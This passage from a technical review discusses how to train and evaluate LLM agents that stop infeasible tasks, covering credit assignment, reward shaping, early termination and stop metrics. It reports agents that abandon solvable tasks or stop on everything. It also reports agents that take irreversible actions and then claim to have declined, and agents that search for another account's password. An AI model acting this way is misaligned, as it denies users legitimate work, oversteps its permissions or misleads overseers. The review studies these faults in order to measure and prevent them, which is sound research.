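| Final score after a blind retry | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Credit for the check, one baseline for both versions | +0.289 | −0.356 | +0.031 |
| Credit for the retry, one baseline for both versions | +0.289 | −0.511 | −0.031 |
| Credit for the check, a baseline for each version | 0 | +0.078 | +0.031 |
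| Credit for the retry, a baseline for each version | 0 | −0.078 | −0.031 |

Both baselines favour the check by the same amount on average. With a common baseline, though, the effect of which version the agent happened to draw is about ten times as large as the difference that training should pick up. A separate baseline for each version removes this effect, and the check gets positive credit exactly where it was useful. A baseline may depend on anything the agent's action cannot influence, including the state of the account, which was fixed before turn 1. A GRPO group already provides such a baseline, since all eight runs face the same account.

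A bias appears when the trainer takes the value after the turn from a forecast instead of from final scores. Suppose the forecast is still 0.5 after another refused write on the read-only account, where the true value is 0.1. The retry then gets −0.111 on that account instead of −0.511, and its average credit over both versions becomes +0.129, compared with +0.031 for the check. Training now favours the retry, because the forecast stays too high after the retry but is corrected after the check. The forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected were too optimistic in the same way.

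Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Before the Rollout Ends*. The scores of unfinished runs may be wrong by any constant amount if the error is the same for every run in the group, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. Here the error differs between runs because some have read the permission record and others have not. The safest choice is to take both values from the final scores of runs on the same version of the task. All of this rests on arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it by training an agent on such pairs.

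### Values from answers and from shared states

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train search agents on questions with known answers, and they measure the value of a prefix by how predictable the correct answer has become. A frozen copy of the untrained model reads the transcript up to each tool call and reports the average log-probability ℓ of the tokens in the correct answer. This number is 0 when the model is certain and more negative the less likely the answer is. The value after k calls is

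V_k = log( (−ℓ_0 + ε) / (−ℓ_k + ε) )

where ε is a small constant. A call that halves the remaining gap earns about 0.69, whether the gap shrinks from 2.0 to 1.0 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A call that returns nothing useful earns 0. Because a search may only list links, while a later click finds the evidence, the credit for a turn also averages in the changes over the next few turns. The trainer adds this credit to the usual GRPO advantage, so a group in which every run fails still teaches the agent something.

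On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed set of documents, training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger Qwen3 model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include whatever ordinary training would have achieved.

An infeasible task has no correct answer, but an agent can still correctly report why it can't be done, for example "the account is read-only until tomorrow". Nobody has tried this, but if the trainer asked the frozen model to predict that report, the permission check would make it far more predictable and would earn a large positive credit. The method would then avoid the trap at turn 8. The retries afterwards would earn roughly zero, so the stop reward and the per-step penalty would still have to provide the pressure to stop.

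Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, start from a proof that failed runs give no information about their own turns. With a success-only reward, the return that a method assigns to the action at turn t is

R_t = η^(T − t) · r_final

where T is the length of the run and η a discount. In a failed run r_final is 0, so every action has a return of 0. Some earlier methods compare actions that different runs took from the same state, but two actions from failed runs still compare as 0 against 0. Their example is a household simulation, ALFWorld, in which the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. One failed run opens the cabinet, which is a useful step, and later wanders off. Another makes a useless move. Both actions get the same poor credit.

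PGPO gives each state a potential, the average return of all visits to that state in the group, including those by successful runs. The credit for an action is the potential of the next state minus that of the current one. For the last action, the run's reward replaces the next state's potential. The trainer then standardizes these credits among actions taken from the same state and weights them more heavily on tasks where few runs succeed.

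On the read-only account with a success-only reward, every potential and every credit is 0, even though the weight is at its maximum. The method cannot create a preference that is missing from the reward. With the staged reward, it gives a credit of +0.116 to a stop at turn 9 and about −0.04 to a retry before standardizing, almost exactly as in the table above.

PGPO treats two moments as the same state if the agent's latest observation is the same text, and a refused write produces the same error message at turn 7 as at turn 30. In the eight runs, the agent sees this message before choosing an action 202 times, 186 of them in the late runs after turn 8. The potential of the message is therefore about 0.103, while that of the permission record is 0.139. The check that leads from the message to the record earns +0.036, while a retry earns 0.

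That is convenient but partly accidental, because it depends on the late runs lowering the potential of a message that meant something different at turn 7. If most runs stopped promptly, the advantage of the check would shrink. A trainer could include in the state whether the run has passed t*, which is already available to the program for tasks with a built-in obstacle.

### Credit from a diagnosis or a judge

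Both of these methods need a number for each prefix. In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead reads its own transcript and the outcome after each run, then lists its errors. Each entry has a category, a turn and an exact quotation from that turn. A program discards entries whose quotation does not match.

A list of errors does not show how much each error matters, so the researchers estimate a weight for each category of error from the outcomes of runs. Within each group that contains both successes and failures, they fit a statistical model that predicts success from how often each category occurred per turn. Categories associated with failure get high weights, and the rest get zero. Each run then receives a total penalty based on its weighted errors, and the trainer divides this penalty among the turns where those errors occurred. A cap keeps the penalty smaller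 than the gap in reward between success and failure. The training update ignores the text of the diagnosis, so it does not directly reward the agent for admitting fewer errors.

In ALFWorld, 95% of groups gave a usable signal under FAULT, compared with 41% under GRPO and 72% under GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state. To test whether the penalty fell on the right turn, Zhu and colleagues had a separate language model mark the decisive error in each failed run without seeing the credits. They then ranked the turns of each run by penalty. A method would score 1 if it always ranked the decisive turn first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266.

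The better localisation coincided with better agent performance on long tasks. Starting from the same checkpoint, the 4-billion-parameter model finished 10.4 points above GiGPO on ALFWorld but 2.7 points below it on short search questions.

In the read-only account example, the weak point would be how the penalties are estimated. Groups in which no run succeeds can't be used in the estimate, so the penalty for "repeats a refused action" would come from solvable tasks, where repeating sometimes works because a lock clears. A trainer would have to include infeasible tasks in the estimate and count a timely stop as a success. Dividing the penalty equally among repeated errors is also a problem. A run that retries from turn 9 to turn 39 makes the same error 31 times, so the first retry, which matters most, gets only 3% of the blame.

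Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, get the credit from an outside judge. They use Jev, the cheap probability model that Vats tested as a controller, and ask it one question per turn: given the task and the log so far, did this step make progress toward completing the task? The last line of the log shows whether the run succeeded. If p is the probability that Jev returns, the credit is

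(p − mean of p over the group) / standard deviation of p over the group

with a floor of 0.1 under the denominator, and the trainer adds it to the ordinary advantage.

With this credit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 90.0% success on ALFWorld, compared with 66.3% without it. On a simulated web shop, it reached 72.2%, compared with 59.1%. The credit helps partly because GRPO alone learns nothing about a task when every attempt fails. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 household tasks and 14 of the 16 shopping tasks. Scoring cost less than $20 in API fees per training run.

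The web shop example is relevant to stopping. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. Measuring credit against all turns in the group would have taught the agent to browse and never buy. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training by checking the average score for each kind of action, so they compared purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. The credit then ranked actions within each kind, and the agent learned which kind to choose from the outcome.

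The same could happen to a stop action. If most early stops are false aborts, a common baseline would discourage stopping everywhere, including at turn 9. Comparing stops only with other stops avoids that, but then the credit can no longer favour stopping over another retry, so the stop reward has to. The judge's question also needs to change, because neither reading a permission record nor stopping makes progress toward completing a migration that cannot be completed, and an accurate judge would score both near zero. A question that also counts establishing or reporting that the task is infeasible might work. But Jev's probability of abandoning a run barely separated failing runs from successful ones in Vats's study, so the trainer should check the scores on labeled tasks first.

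Tasks with a known t* are a better test of credit assignment than a second language model's scores. On an infeasible task, the trainer can measure how much of the negative credit falls on turns after t* and how much falls on the turns that led the agent to the evidence.

### What a bonus at the stop does

Trainers have long added bonuses for progress to rewards that arrive only at the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. They assign a potential Φ to every state and add to each step the bonus

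F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount. A bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best. Any other form may change it unless the designer knows more about the environment.

With γ = 1, the bonuses in a run add up to the potential of its last state minus that of its first. All runs of a task begin in the same state, so if the last state's potential is always zero, the bonuses shift every run's total by the same amount and leave the ranking of runs unchanged. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the final state to subtract its potential, so that potential must be zero.

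*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the failure with an agent that can choose between two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonuses, the agent receives 1,000 for reaching the worthless goal and 110 for reaching the good one.

The same error in a stop reward changes when stopping is best. Suppose the potential in the migration is 0.02 per batch of records copied. In the version that becomes infeasible at turn 12, the database slows at that turn to one batch every two turns. The agent has copied six batches by then, and if it continues, it will have copied 20 by turn 39. The stop reward is again a flat 0.3 and the step cost is 0.005.

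| | Stop at turn 13 | Stop at turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.235 | 0.100 |
| Bonus, with the potential kept at the stop | 0.355 | 0.500 |
| Bonus, with the potential set to zero at the stop | 0.235 | 0.100 |

In the middle row, each futile batch adds 0.02 to the final potential and loses 0.01 in turn penalties, so the agent scores highest by copying until the last moment. Reaching the turn limit also ends a run. If the trainer zeroes the potential only when the agent stops, a run that reaches turn 40 without stopping scores −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, twice as much as one that stops at that turn.

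*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the last potential is set to zero and only reaching the goal is rewarded, all runs that miss the goal get the same total reward, however close they came. Its method therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. Every run misses the goal on an infeasible task, so only the stop reward and the step cost, not a safe bonus, can make an agent prefer stopping promptly to stopping late.

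A safe bonus has no effect in plain GRPO, which scores the whole run. The bonus shifts every total in the group by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. The bonus helps only when the trainer credits turns separately. In that case, the change in value from one turn to the next is itself a safe bonus, with the value as the potential. The value is zero once the run has ended, because no more reward can follow.

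The guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed, as the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses, but value estimates change as the agent learns. Zheng and colleagues recompute their potentials for every group and rescale the differences, and they state that their method does not have the guarantee. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that their credit can change what the agent ends up learning. The frozen model in TRACE keeps the potential fixed, but that potential is not zero at the end, so a run earns credit for making the answer predictable even if the agent then answers wrongly. A trainer who uses any of these methods with a stop action should check the timing of stops directly instead of relying on the theorem.

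### Runs that the trainer ends

A trainer can also keep pointless turns from influencing the agent by leaving them out of training. If a program ends a run that looks lost, the trainer saves compute and the later turns never enter the update. Like Gill and colleagues' controller, this does not by itself teach the agent to stop.

*ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical reasoning. It uses PPO, an older training method in which a second network, the critic, predicts the value of each prefix. At every token, the program measures how much less likely the chosen token was than the most likely one. It keeps a running average of these gaps and ends the run when the average is too high for the critic's predicted value. A run with a higher predicted value can therefore deviate more before the program ends it. When the program ends a run, it gives the final token a reward of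 −1.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO reached an average accuracy of 73.2% on three sets of problems, compared with 71.2% for ordinary PPO, and used 22% fewer tokens in training. Accuracy also depended on where the program cut. On the hardest set, ESPO reached 46.3%, while random cuts at the same rate gave 42.4%. Removing the penalty gave 43.7%.

Li and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 2.7%, but they describe it in one place as a share of correct runs and in another as a share of all runs. If it is a share of all runs, and the program ends about a quarter of them as intended, then roughly one in nine of the runs it ends would have succeeded.

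ESPO teaches the model to avoid the kind of text that precedes a cut, which is useful when the text contains an error, but it does not give the model a stop action. The paper leaves agents with tools to future work, and for them the penalty could do harm. If a similar rule ended the migration as soon as the permission record appeared, the check at turn 8 would receive the −1. This is the worst case of the trap of the revealing turn, since a run that never checked might continue to turn 40 without any penalty.

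Yao and colleagues end every training run at turn 40, regardless of how well it is going. Their method, CER, has a language model score each unfinished run on a list of criteria for that task, such as whether the agent found the relevant code or recovered from a wrong idea. The criteria come from earlier finished runs whose outcomes are known. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each run's score and uses the result as the advantage. If a group's runs are too similar to tell apart, the trainer draws another group.

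They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software repair, using three separate splits of SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 51.6% of the held-out repairs, compared with 49.7% after training on full runs with real test results, and it used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. The 1.9-point difference is small, and the reported error margins do not include variation between training runs. The scores also agreed with the test results on which of two runs was better only 60.9% of the time. In a third arm, the trainer let each run finish and used the real result, but updated the model on only the first 40 turns. This gave 49.8%, almost the same as training on every turn, so the later turns seem to have added little.

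Later turns matter more for an agent that has to stop, because some obstacles only appear there. In the versions of the migration where t* comes at turn 22 or 30, cutting every run at turn 20 would remove the evidence of the obstacle. CER's criteria could in principle reward a prompt, accurate stop, but only if the earlier runs included such stops and the trainer had scored them as good.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Courage to Stop*, describe continuing a failing episode as a sunk cost fallacy in reinforcement learning. Their method, LEAST, works on simulated robots and mazes. At each step, LEAST ends the episode and starts a new one if the value of the agent's current action is below the median value at the same step in recent episodes. The threshold is more lenient where the value network is still learning a lot, so that the agent can explore unfamiliar situations.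 The method improved several standard algorithms, and on one image-based task training converged about 30% faster.

During training, a threshold outside the agent determines when to stop. The trained robot does not choose to stop, despite the name, which stands for "learn to stop". The threshold is also relative to the agent's own recent past. If every episode were the read-only migration, the median would fall to the level of a hopeless run, and about half of the hopeless runs would look no worse than usual.

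A trainer who knows t* can save compute while teaching the agent to stop. The agent keeps its stop action, and the program ends an infeasible run only if the agent has not stopped within, say, 12 turns of t*. A run ended this way earns no stop reward. In the eight-run example, the six late runs then end at turn 20 with a score of −0.1 each. The group takes 138 turns instead of 258, and the advantages grow in size to +0.266 for the two runs that stopped promptly and −0.089 for the other six. The solvable twins keep their full 40 turns, and since the two versions look the same until t*, the agent cannot use the shorter limit to recognise an infeasible task early.

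This combination is untested, and the cut can come too soon. If none of the eight runs in the group stops before turn 20, they all score −0.1 and provide no training signal, whereas training could have reinforced a stop at turn 25. Early in training, when most stops are late, the trainer should allow more turns after t*, then reduce the allowance as the agent improves.

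## Training the agent and testing when it stops

A stop reward can reinforce a timely stop only if the agent sometimes makes one. If each run has a 1% chance of stopping soon after t*, only 8% of groups of eight runs contain such a stop. If the chance is 20%, the share rises to 83%. The trainer should therefore first show the agent examples of well-timed stops, then use reinforcement learning on a mixture of solvable and infeasible tasks, and finally test the agent on tasks it has not seen. Before training, the trainer should measure what the agent does when its prompt simply tells it to stop, since training has to improve on that.

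### What instructions achieve without training

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates tools such as a bank account or a smart lock. Each request is harmless but leaves out something important, so an agent that guesses can do damage. The models ran with three prompts: a standard one, one that also allowed them to quit, and one that required them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

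Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The requirement to quit raised it by 0.39 according to the conference abstract (0.40 in the full paper) and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Runs that quit when required to | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
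| Qwen3 8B | 35% | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average drop in helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. Helpfulness fell by 0.10 on average for the six proprietary models and rose by 0.04 for the six open ones. Every scenario also contained a hazard, so we cannot tell from the study how often the instruction would make a model quit a task that it could safely finish.

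Claude 4 Sonnet evidently could recognise many of these situations and needed only a rule to act on. Such a model needs less training on whether to stop, so its training should concentrate on when. The instruction had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which would need examples. This evidence is indirect because the scenarios test ambiguity and risk rather than infeasible tasks, but the escalation tool that Chen and colleagues gave their coding agents had a similar effect.

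Prompting works less well on agents that developers have specialised for acting. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju et al., 2026) tested agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. It changed ordinary instructions into impossible ones, such as a request to click the red button when every visible button is blue. The correct response is to end the task and report the conflict. A prompt to check feasibility first raised GPT-5's rate of correct stops from 3% to 50% and left its success on feasible tasks unchanged. The same prompt raised the rate only from 1% to 3% for UI-Venus, a model built for operating screens. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway.

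To get agents to stop when they recognize an impossible task, Huang and colleagues altered the models' hidden states while the agents worked, without retraining. They compared hidden states on matching feasible and impossible instructions to find the direction in which an impossible instruction shifts the state. When the current state points far enough in that direction, a program adds a second direction that makes ending the task more likely than clicking. Together with the prompt, this raised the rate of correct stops across five open models from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on feasible tasks fell from 75.8% to 73.2%.

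In most of these tests, the agent saw one screen and chose one action, so the results show whether it stops but not when. In a smaller test, 50 of 100 tasks had a conflict that became visible only after several steps. Correct stops on those tasks rose from 2% to 12% with the prompt and to 36% with both methods. Based on the reported averages, success on the 50 feasible tasks fell only slightly, from about 50% to 48%.

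### Showing the agent a good stop

The trainer can take a failed run of the read-only migration, cut it after turn 8, and add a stop with an accurate report as turn 9. A second example, from the solvable twin, has the same first seven turns, but the permission record shows write access and the agent retries the write. A third ends after the second refused write, and the right next action is to read the permission record. Training on all three teaches the agent to check when in doubt and to stop only when it has enough evidence.

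The trainer should compute the loss only on the last action of each example, so that the agent doesn't also learn to imitate the mistakes and wasted turns before it. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models that had to find paths through a network of nodes. They took valid partial paths and added one illegal move to each, followed by a special abort token. Only the abort token counted towards the loss, so the models learned to flag illegal moves without learning to make them.

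When a model produces the token, a program discards the attempt and starts again from the original prompt. Feng and colleagues compared this method with models trained only on correct solutions, which could also retry when an output failed a basic check.

| Task | Valid answers without abort training | Valid answers with it | Attempts per problem with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths in a network, larger model | 95.0–98.3% | 98.9–99.7% | 1.03–1.09 |
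| Countdown number puzzles | about 41% | about 49% | 3.7 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 70.4% | 93.3% | 1.10 |

The Blocksworld figure overstates the benefit, because the model with abort training saw nine times as many examples. A comparison model with the same number of updates reached about 86.5%, so the abort token accounts for only about 7 of the 23 points. A trainer who adds examples of stopping to an agent's training data needs the same comparison.

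On the largest networks, the training also lowered validity on a single attempt, by about 11 percentage points in the smaller models and up to 2.8 in the larger ones. Training a small agent to stop may therefore make it somewhat less skilled at the task. In the larger models, 94–99% of aborts came when a valid answer was no longer possible, compared with 68–94% in the smaller ones.

Masking the correct steps before an error seems to help. On Countdown, with the same token budget, Feng and colleagues' method reached 51.5%, compared with 49.3% for a method that also trains the model on those steps. However, the abort token marks an illegal last move rather than an impossible task, and the model then starts again. On a read-only account, a restart would fail in the same way, so the agent needs a stop action that ends the run and reports the obstacle.

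Training on examples alone is not enough. *ESTAR* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, notes that fine-tuning on reference data often leads to memorisation. An agent that has seen many stops at turn 9 might just learn to stop at turn 9. *ESTAR* therefore follows fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model's proposal to stop ends the run only if a check confirms that the model can already give a valid solution. For an agent on an infeasible task, the label t* can provide that check.

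### Adding infeasible tasks to the training mix

Reinforcement learning should start on solvable tasks and add infeasible ones once the agent succeeds often enough that attempting a task earns more reward on average than quitting. *Bench2Robust* follows this kind of order. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks in which tools fail. In some runs a retry works, in others the agent must switch to a different tool, and in the rest the task cannot be completed.

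| Phase | Retry works | Switch needed | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The trainer moves to the next phase when the agent meets set thresholds. To leave phase 4, for example, the agent must hand over to a human on more than half of the impossible tasks, average fewer than 15 turns, and do no worse on the solvable ones.

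The agent gets no reward for a correct stop, because the researchers feared that such a reward would encourage premature stopping. Instead, they instruct the agent in its prompt to retry at least once, try alternative tools, and hand over only after exhausting both options. The prompt also lists how often runs have recovered from each kind of error with each tool.

One part of the reward does discourage pointless retries, since three identical calls halve the reward and four reduce it to zero. In the read-only migration, an agent that has carried out a fifth of the required actions keeps a partial reward of 0.06 if it stops after two refused writes, and loses it after four. But it also keeps the 0.06 if it spends the remaining turns on varied, harmless commands, so this penalty does not train it to stop.

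The agent handed over 23.7% of runs before it met impossible tasks and 33.3% in later phases. If these percentages are of all runs, some of the later handovers must have been on solvable tasks, because at most a quarter of the tasks were impossible. The researchers treat the share of handovers as a diagnostic and do not claim that the handovers were correct.

The test used 402 new tasks, all solvable. Without tool failures, the agent succeeded on 64.3% of them before training and 63.9% after. With tool failures, the untrained agent succeeded on 20.1%, or 36.9% with the guidance in its prompt. Training raised these rates to 26.4% and 40.8%. In a separate test, ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO changed success by less than one percentage point. When tools failed, the trained agent with guidance took more steps than the untrained agent without it (13.4 against 10.3). The experiment shows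 that an agent can practise on impossible tasks without losing skill on solvable ones. It doesn't show that the agent learns to stop in time, because the test included no impossible tasks. The results also come from only one training run per model.

*Bench2Robust* chose a final share of 25% infeasible tasks without comparing it with other shares. A very low share gives the agent too little practice with infeasible tasks. The paper uses batches of 16 tasks, so at a 2% share only about one batch in four would include an infeasible task, while at 25% the average batch has four.

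A high share of infeasible tasks in training can also make the agent stop too early, because it learns to expect the same share later. In the earlier optimal stopping example with r = 0.2 and c = 0.02, an agent that trains on 30% infeasible tasks should stop after 11 failed turns, which abandons 4.2% of doable tasks. If only 5% of users' tasks are infeasible, it should wait for 18 failures, which would abandon 0.6% of doable tasks, about a seventh as many.

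The share of impossible tasks in training matters only when the evidence is uncertain. A permission record, for example, settles whether an account is read-only, however rare such accounts are. A reasonable schedule would raise the share until the agent stops reliably, then lower it towards the share among users' real tasks, though nobody seems to have tested such a schedule.

### Signs of a badly trained agent

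Training can produce four faults, and the ten versions of the migration with their solvable twins can reveal each of them.

| Fault | On infeasible tasks | On solvable twins |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on everything | Almost every run stops, often before t* | Success collapses and runs are short |
| Never stops | Runs reach turn 40 | Success is normal |
| Stops at a fixed turn | The stop comes at the same turn whatever t* is | Long runs end at that turn |
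| Reacts to surface cues | Stops come before t* and change when the wording changes | Runs end at the first familiar warning |

When Lin and colleagues skipped the supervised examples, their forecaster's behaviour amounted to stopping on every task. Huang and colleagues deliberately produced the same fault by steering their agents towards ending the task on every input, not just when the hidden state indicated a conflict. Success on feasible tasks fell from 70.8% to 46.2% in one model and from 76.8% to 29.2% in another. A rising stop rate on solvable tasks is the warning sign during training. *Bench2Robust* ends its last phase early if the agent keeps handing over too often.

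If the agent never stops, the trainer should read some of the transcripts. If the agent never mentions the read-only account, it has not recognised the obstacle and may need more examples of the evidence. If it mentions the account and then tries another write, it has recognised the obstacle but not acted on it, which is the problem Huang and colleagues found. The training examples should then show the agent stopping right after the sentence that names the obstacle.

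The average delay can hide the fact that an agent always stops at the same turn. Across the ten versions, t* averages 16.7, so an agent that always stops at turn 18 has an average delay of only 1.3 turns. But it stops too early in five versions and up to 18 turns late in the others, and it fails every twin that needs more than 18 turns. Plotting the stopping turn against t* shows this clearly, because the points form a flat line instead of rising with t*.

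To check whether the agent relies on surface cues, the trainer can reword an error without changing its cause, or keep the wording and make the cause temporary. The agent's decision to stop should depend on the cause. In their Countdown examples, Feng and colleagues mixed wildly wrong results with results that were off by only 1 to 3, so the model could not rely on a number looking odd. The trainer should also reserve some kinds of obstacle for testing, such as the missing table and the approval rule in versions 6 and 10. Huang and colleagues similarly calibrated their method on one collection of screens and tested it on another. For one model, correct stops fell only from 70% to 65–66%.

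### Measuring the stops

Five measures cover what matters: detection delay, false aborts, turns saved, side effects, and success on the solvable twins. Each needs some care.

The average detection delay has to include runs that never stop. Suppose that on the read-only account, one run of eight stops at turn 9 and the other seven reach the 40-turn limit. The average delay is 1 if the trainer includes only the run that stopped, but about 28 if the trainer counts the other seven as stopping at turn 40. The trainer should count stops before t* separately, because their negative delays would offset late stops in the average.

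The trainer should count false aborts per run, as Ruan and colleagues do, and not per prefix. Comparing success rates with and without the stop action takes many runs. If the agent succeeds on 70% of solvable twins and 5% of those successes turn into false aborts, the success rate falls by 3.5 points, and it takes about 1,400 runs in each arm for that difference to be twice its standard error. It takes fewer runs to resume every stopped run on a solvable twin several times from where it stopped, with the stop action disabled, and count how often it succeeds. The result is an estimate, because an agent may behave a little differently without a stop action.

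To measure how many turns stopping saves, the trainer should run the same agent on the same infeasible tasks without a stop action. Stopping at turn 9 saves 31 turns if the agent would otherwise have reached turn 40, but only 16 if it would have given up at turn 25.

Side effects matter because an agent can do harm and still give an accurate final report. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have declined the task. They call this post-hoc abstention. Their test environments sort tools by whether they look something up, verify a condition, or change something. A program can use these categories to count the changes an agent made after t*, without relying on the agent's own account. For the migration, the count should include any search for another account's password.

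Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, offer two measures for tasks without a known t*. They divide each task into subgoals and define

redundancy steps = total steps − step at which the agent last reached a new subgoal

progress degradation = max(progress without early exit − progress with it, 0)

where progress is the share of subgoals reached. A completed task has no redundancy steps, and a run that reaches no subgoal counts all of its steps as redundant.

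The experiments covered four open models in five simulated environments, with a limit of 40 steps and no training. One method adds an exit instruction to the agent's prompt. The other has the same model judge after every step whether the run should end. The table shows three of the cases.

| Model and environment | Method | Success | Redundancy steps | Progress degradation | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
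| Llama 3.1 70B, household tasks | None | 76.1% | 2.3 | – | 19.0 |
| | Separate check | 70.2% | 1.4 | 8.7 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 24B, household tasks | None | 58.2% | 5.0 | – | 25.9 |
| | Exit instruction | 31.3% | 4.0 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| | Separate check | 57.5% | 4.5 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grid of rooms | None | 41.1% | 8.2 | – | 27.1 |
| | Separate check | 16.1% | 1.6 | 30.5 | 6.6 |

Lu and colleagues call the loss in performance minor. That fits the separate check on Mistral 24B, but in the last case the agent stopped after 6.6 steps on average and lost more than half of its successes. The best method also differed between models, so a stopping prompt that works for one agent needs to be tested again with another.

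Redundancy steps and progress degradation are both biased measures. In the read-only migration, if the agent completes its last subgoal, the script, at turn 5 and stops at turn 9, it has four redundancy steps, although it used three of them to find out that the task was infeasible. An agent could reduce this number by not investigating. Progress degradation counts losses but ignores gains, so chance differences between two runs make it positive even if stopping does no harm. For Llama 3.1 70B on household tasks, combining the two methods raised average progress from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet progress degradation was 5.8. A trainer can estimate this noise by computing progress degradation between two sets of runs without early exit.

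The study also shows that stopping early can help when another model takes over. When Mistral 24B exited early on a household task, Llama 3.1 70B continued with the remaining steps. Success rose by more than 10% over Mistral alone with the same 40-step limit, and the pair failed only two tasks that Mistral would have solved alone. Llama alone did better still, at 76.1%, so the benefit of the handoff is that the larger model is used only when the smaller one stops.

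### When infeasible tasks are rare

Whether an agent's stops do more good than harm depends on how many of its tasks are infeasible. Let f be that share, D the turns saved on each infeasible task, s the success rate on solvable tasks without early stops, and a the share of those successes that the agent aborts. Then

turns saved per lost success = f·D / ((1 − f)·s·a)

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, with D = 31, s = 70% and a = 5%.

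| Infeasible share | Turns saved | Successes lost | Turns saved per lost success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 310 | 34.7 | 9 |
| 2% | 620 | 34.3 | 18 |
| 10% | 3,100 | 31.5 | 98 |
| 25% | 7,750 | 26.3 | 295 |

The agent is equally good at stopping in every row. When 10% of tasks are impossible, it saves 98 turns for each success it loses, which may be acceptable if the tasks take little compute. At 2%, it saves only 18. A successful run of the smaller migration takes 20 turns, so rerunning the lost tasks would take more turns than the stops saved. To get back to 98, the agent would have to lower its false abort rate from 5% to about 0.9%. The calculation leaves out the turns that false aborts save. It also leaves out any harm that a timely stop prevents, such as a search for passwords, which could justify stopping even when the saved compute does not.

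The same reasoning applies to choosing between two agents. In Lin and colleagues' tests of stopping at the first forecast of failure, GPT-5.2 saved 64% of the tokens on failed runs and had a false-abort rate of 6.6%, while Claude Opus 4.7 saved 28% and had a rate of 2.2%. If those rates are shares of the successful runs and all runs use about the same compute, GPT-5.2's stopping behavior is the better choice when failures and successes are equally common and a success is worth less than about eight times the compute of a run. With one failure for every nine successes, it is better only if a success is worth less than the compute of a single run, which few users would accept. A false-abort rate that looks fine on a test set where half of the tasks are infeasible can therefore be far too high in use, so the trainer should repeat the calculation with the share of infeasible tasks that users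 bring.
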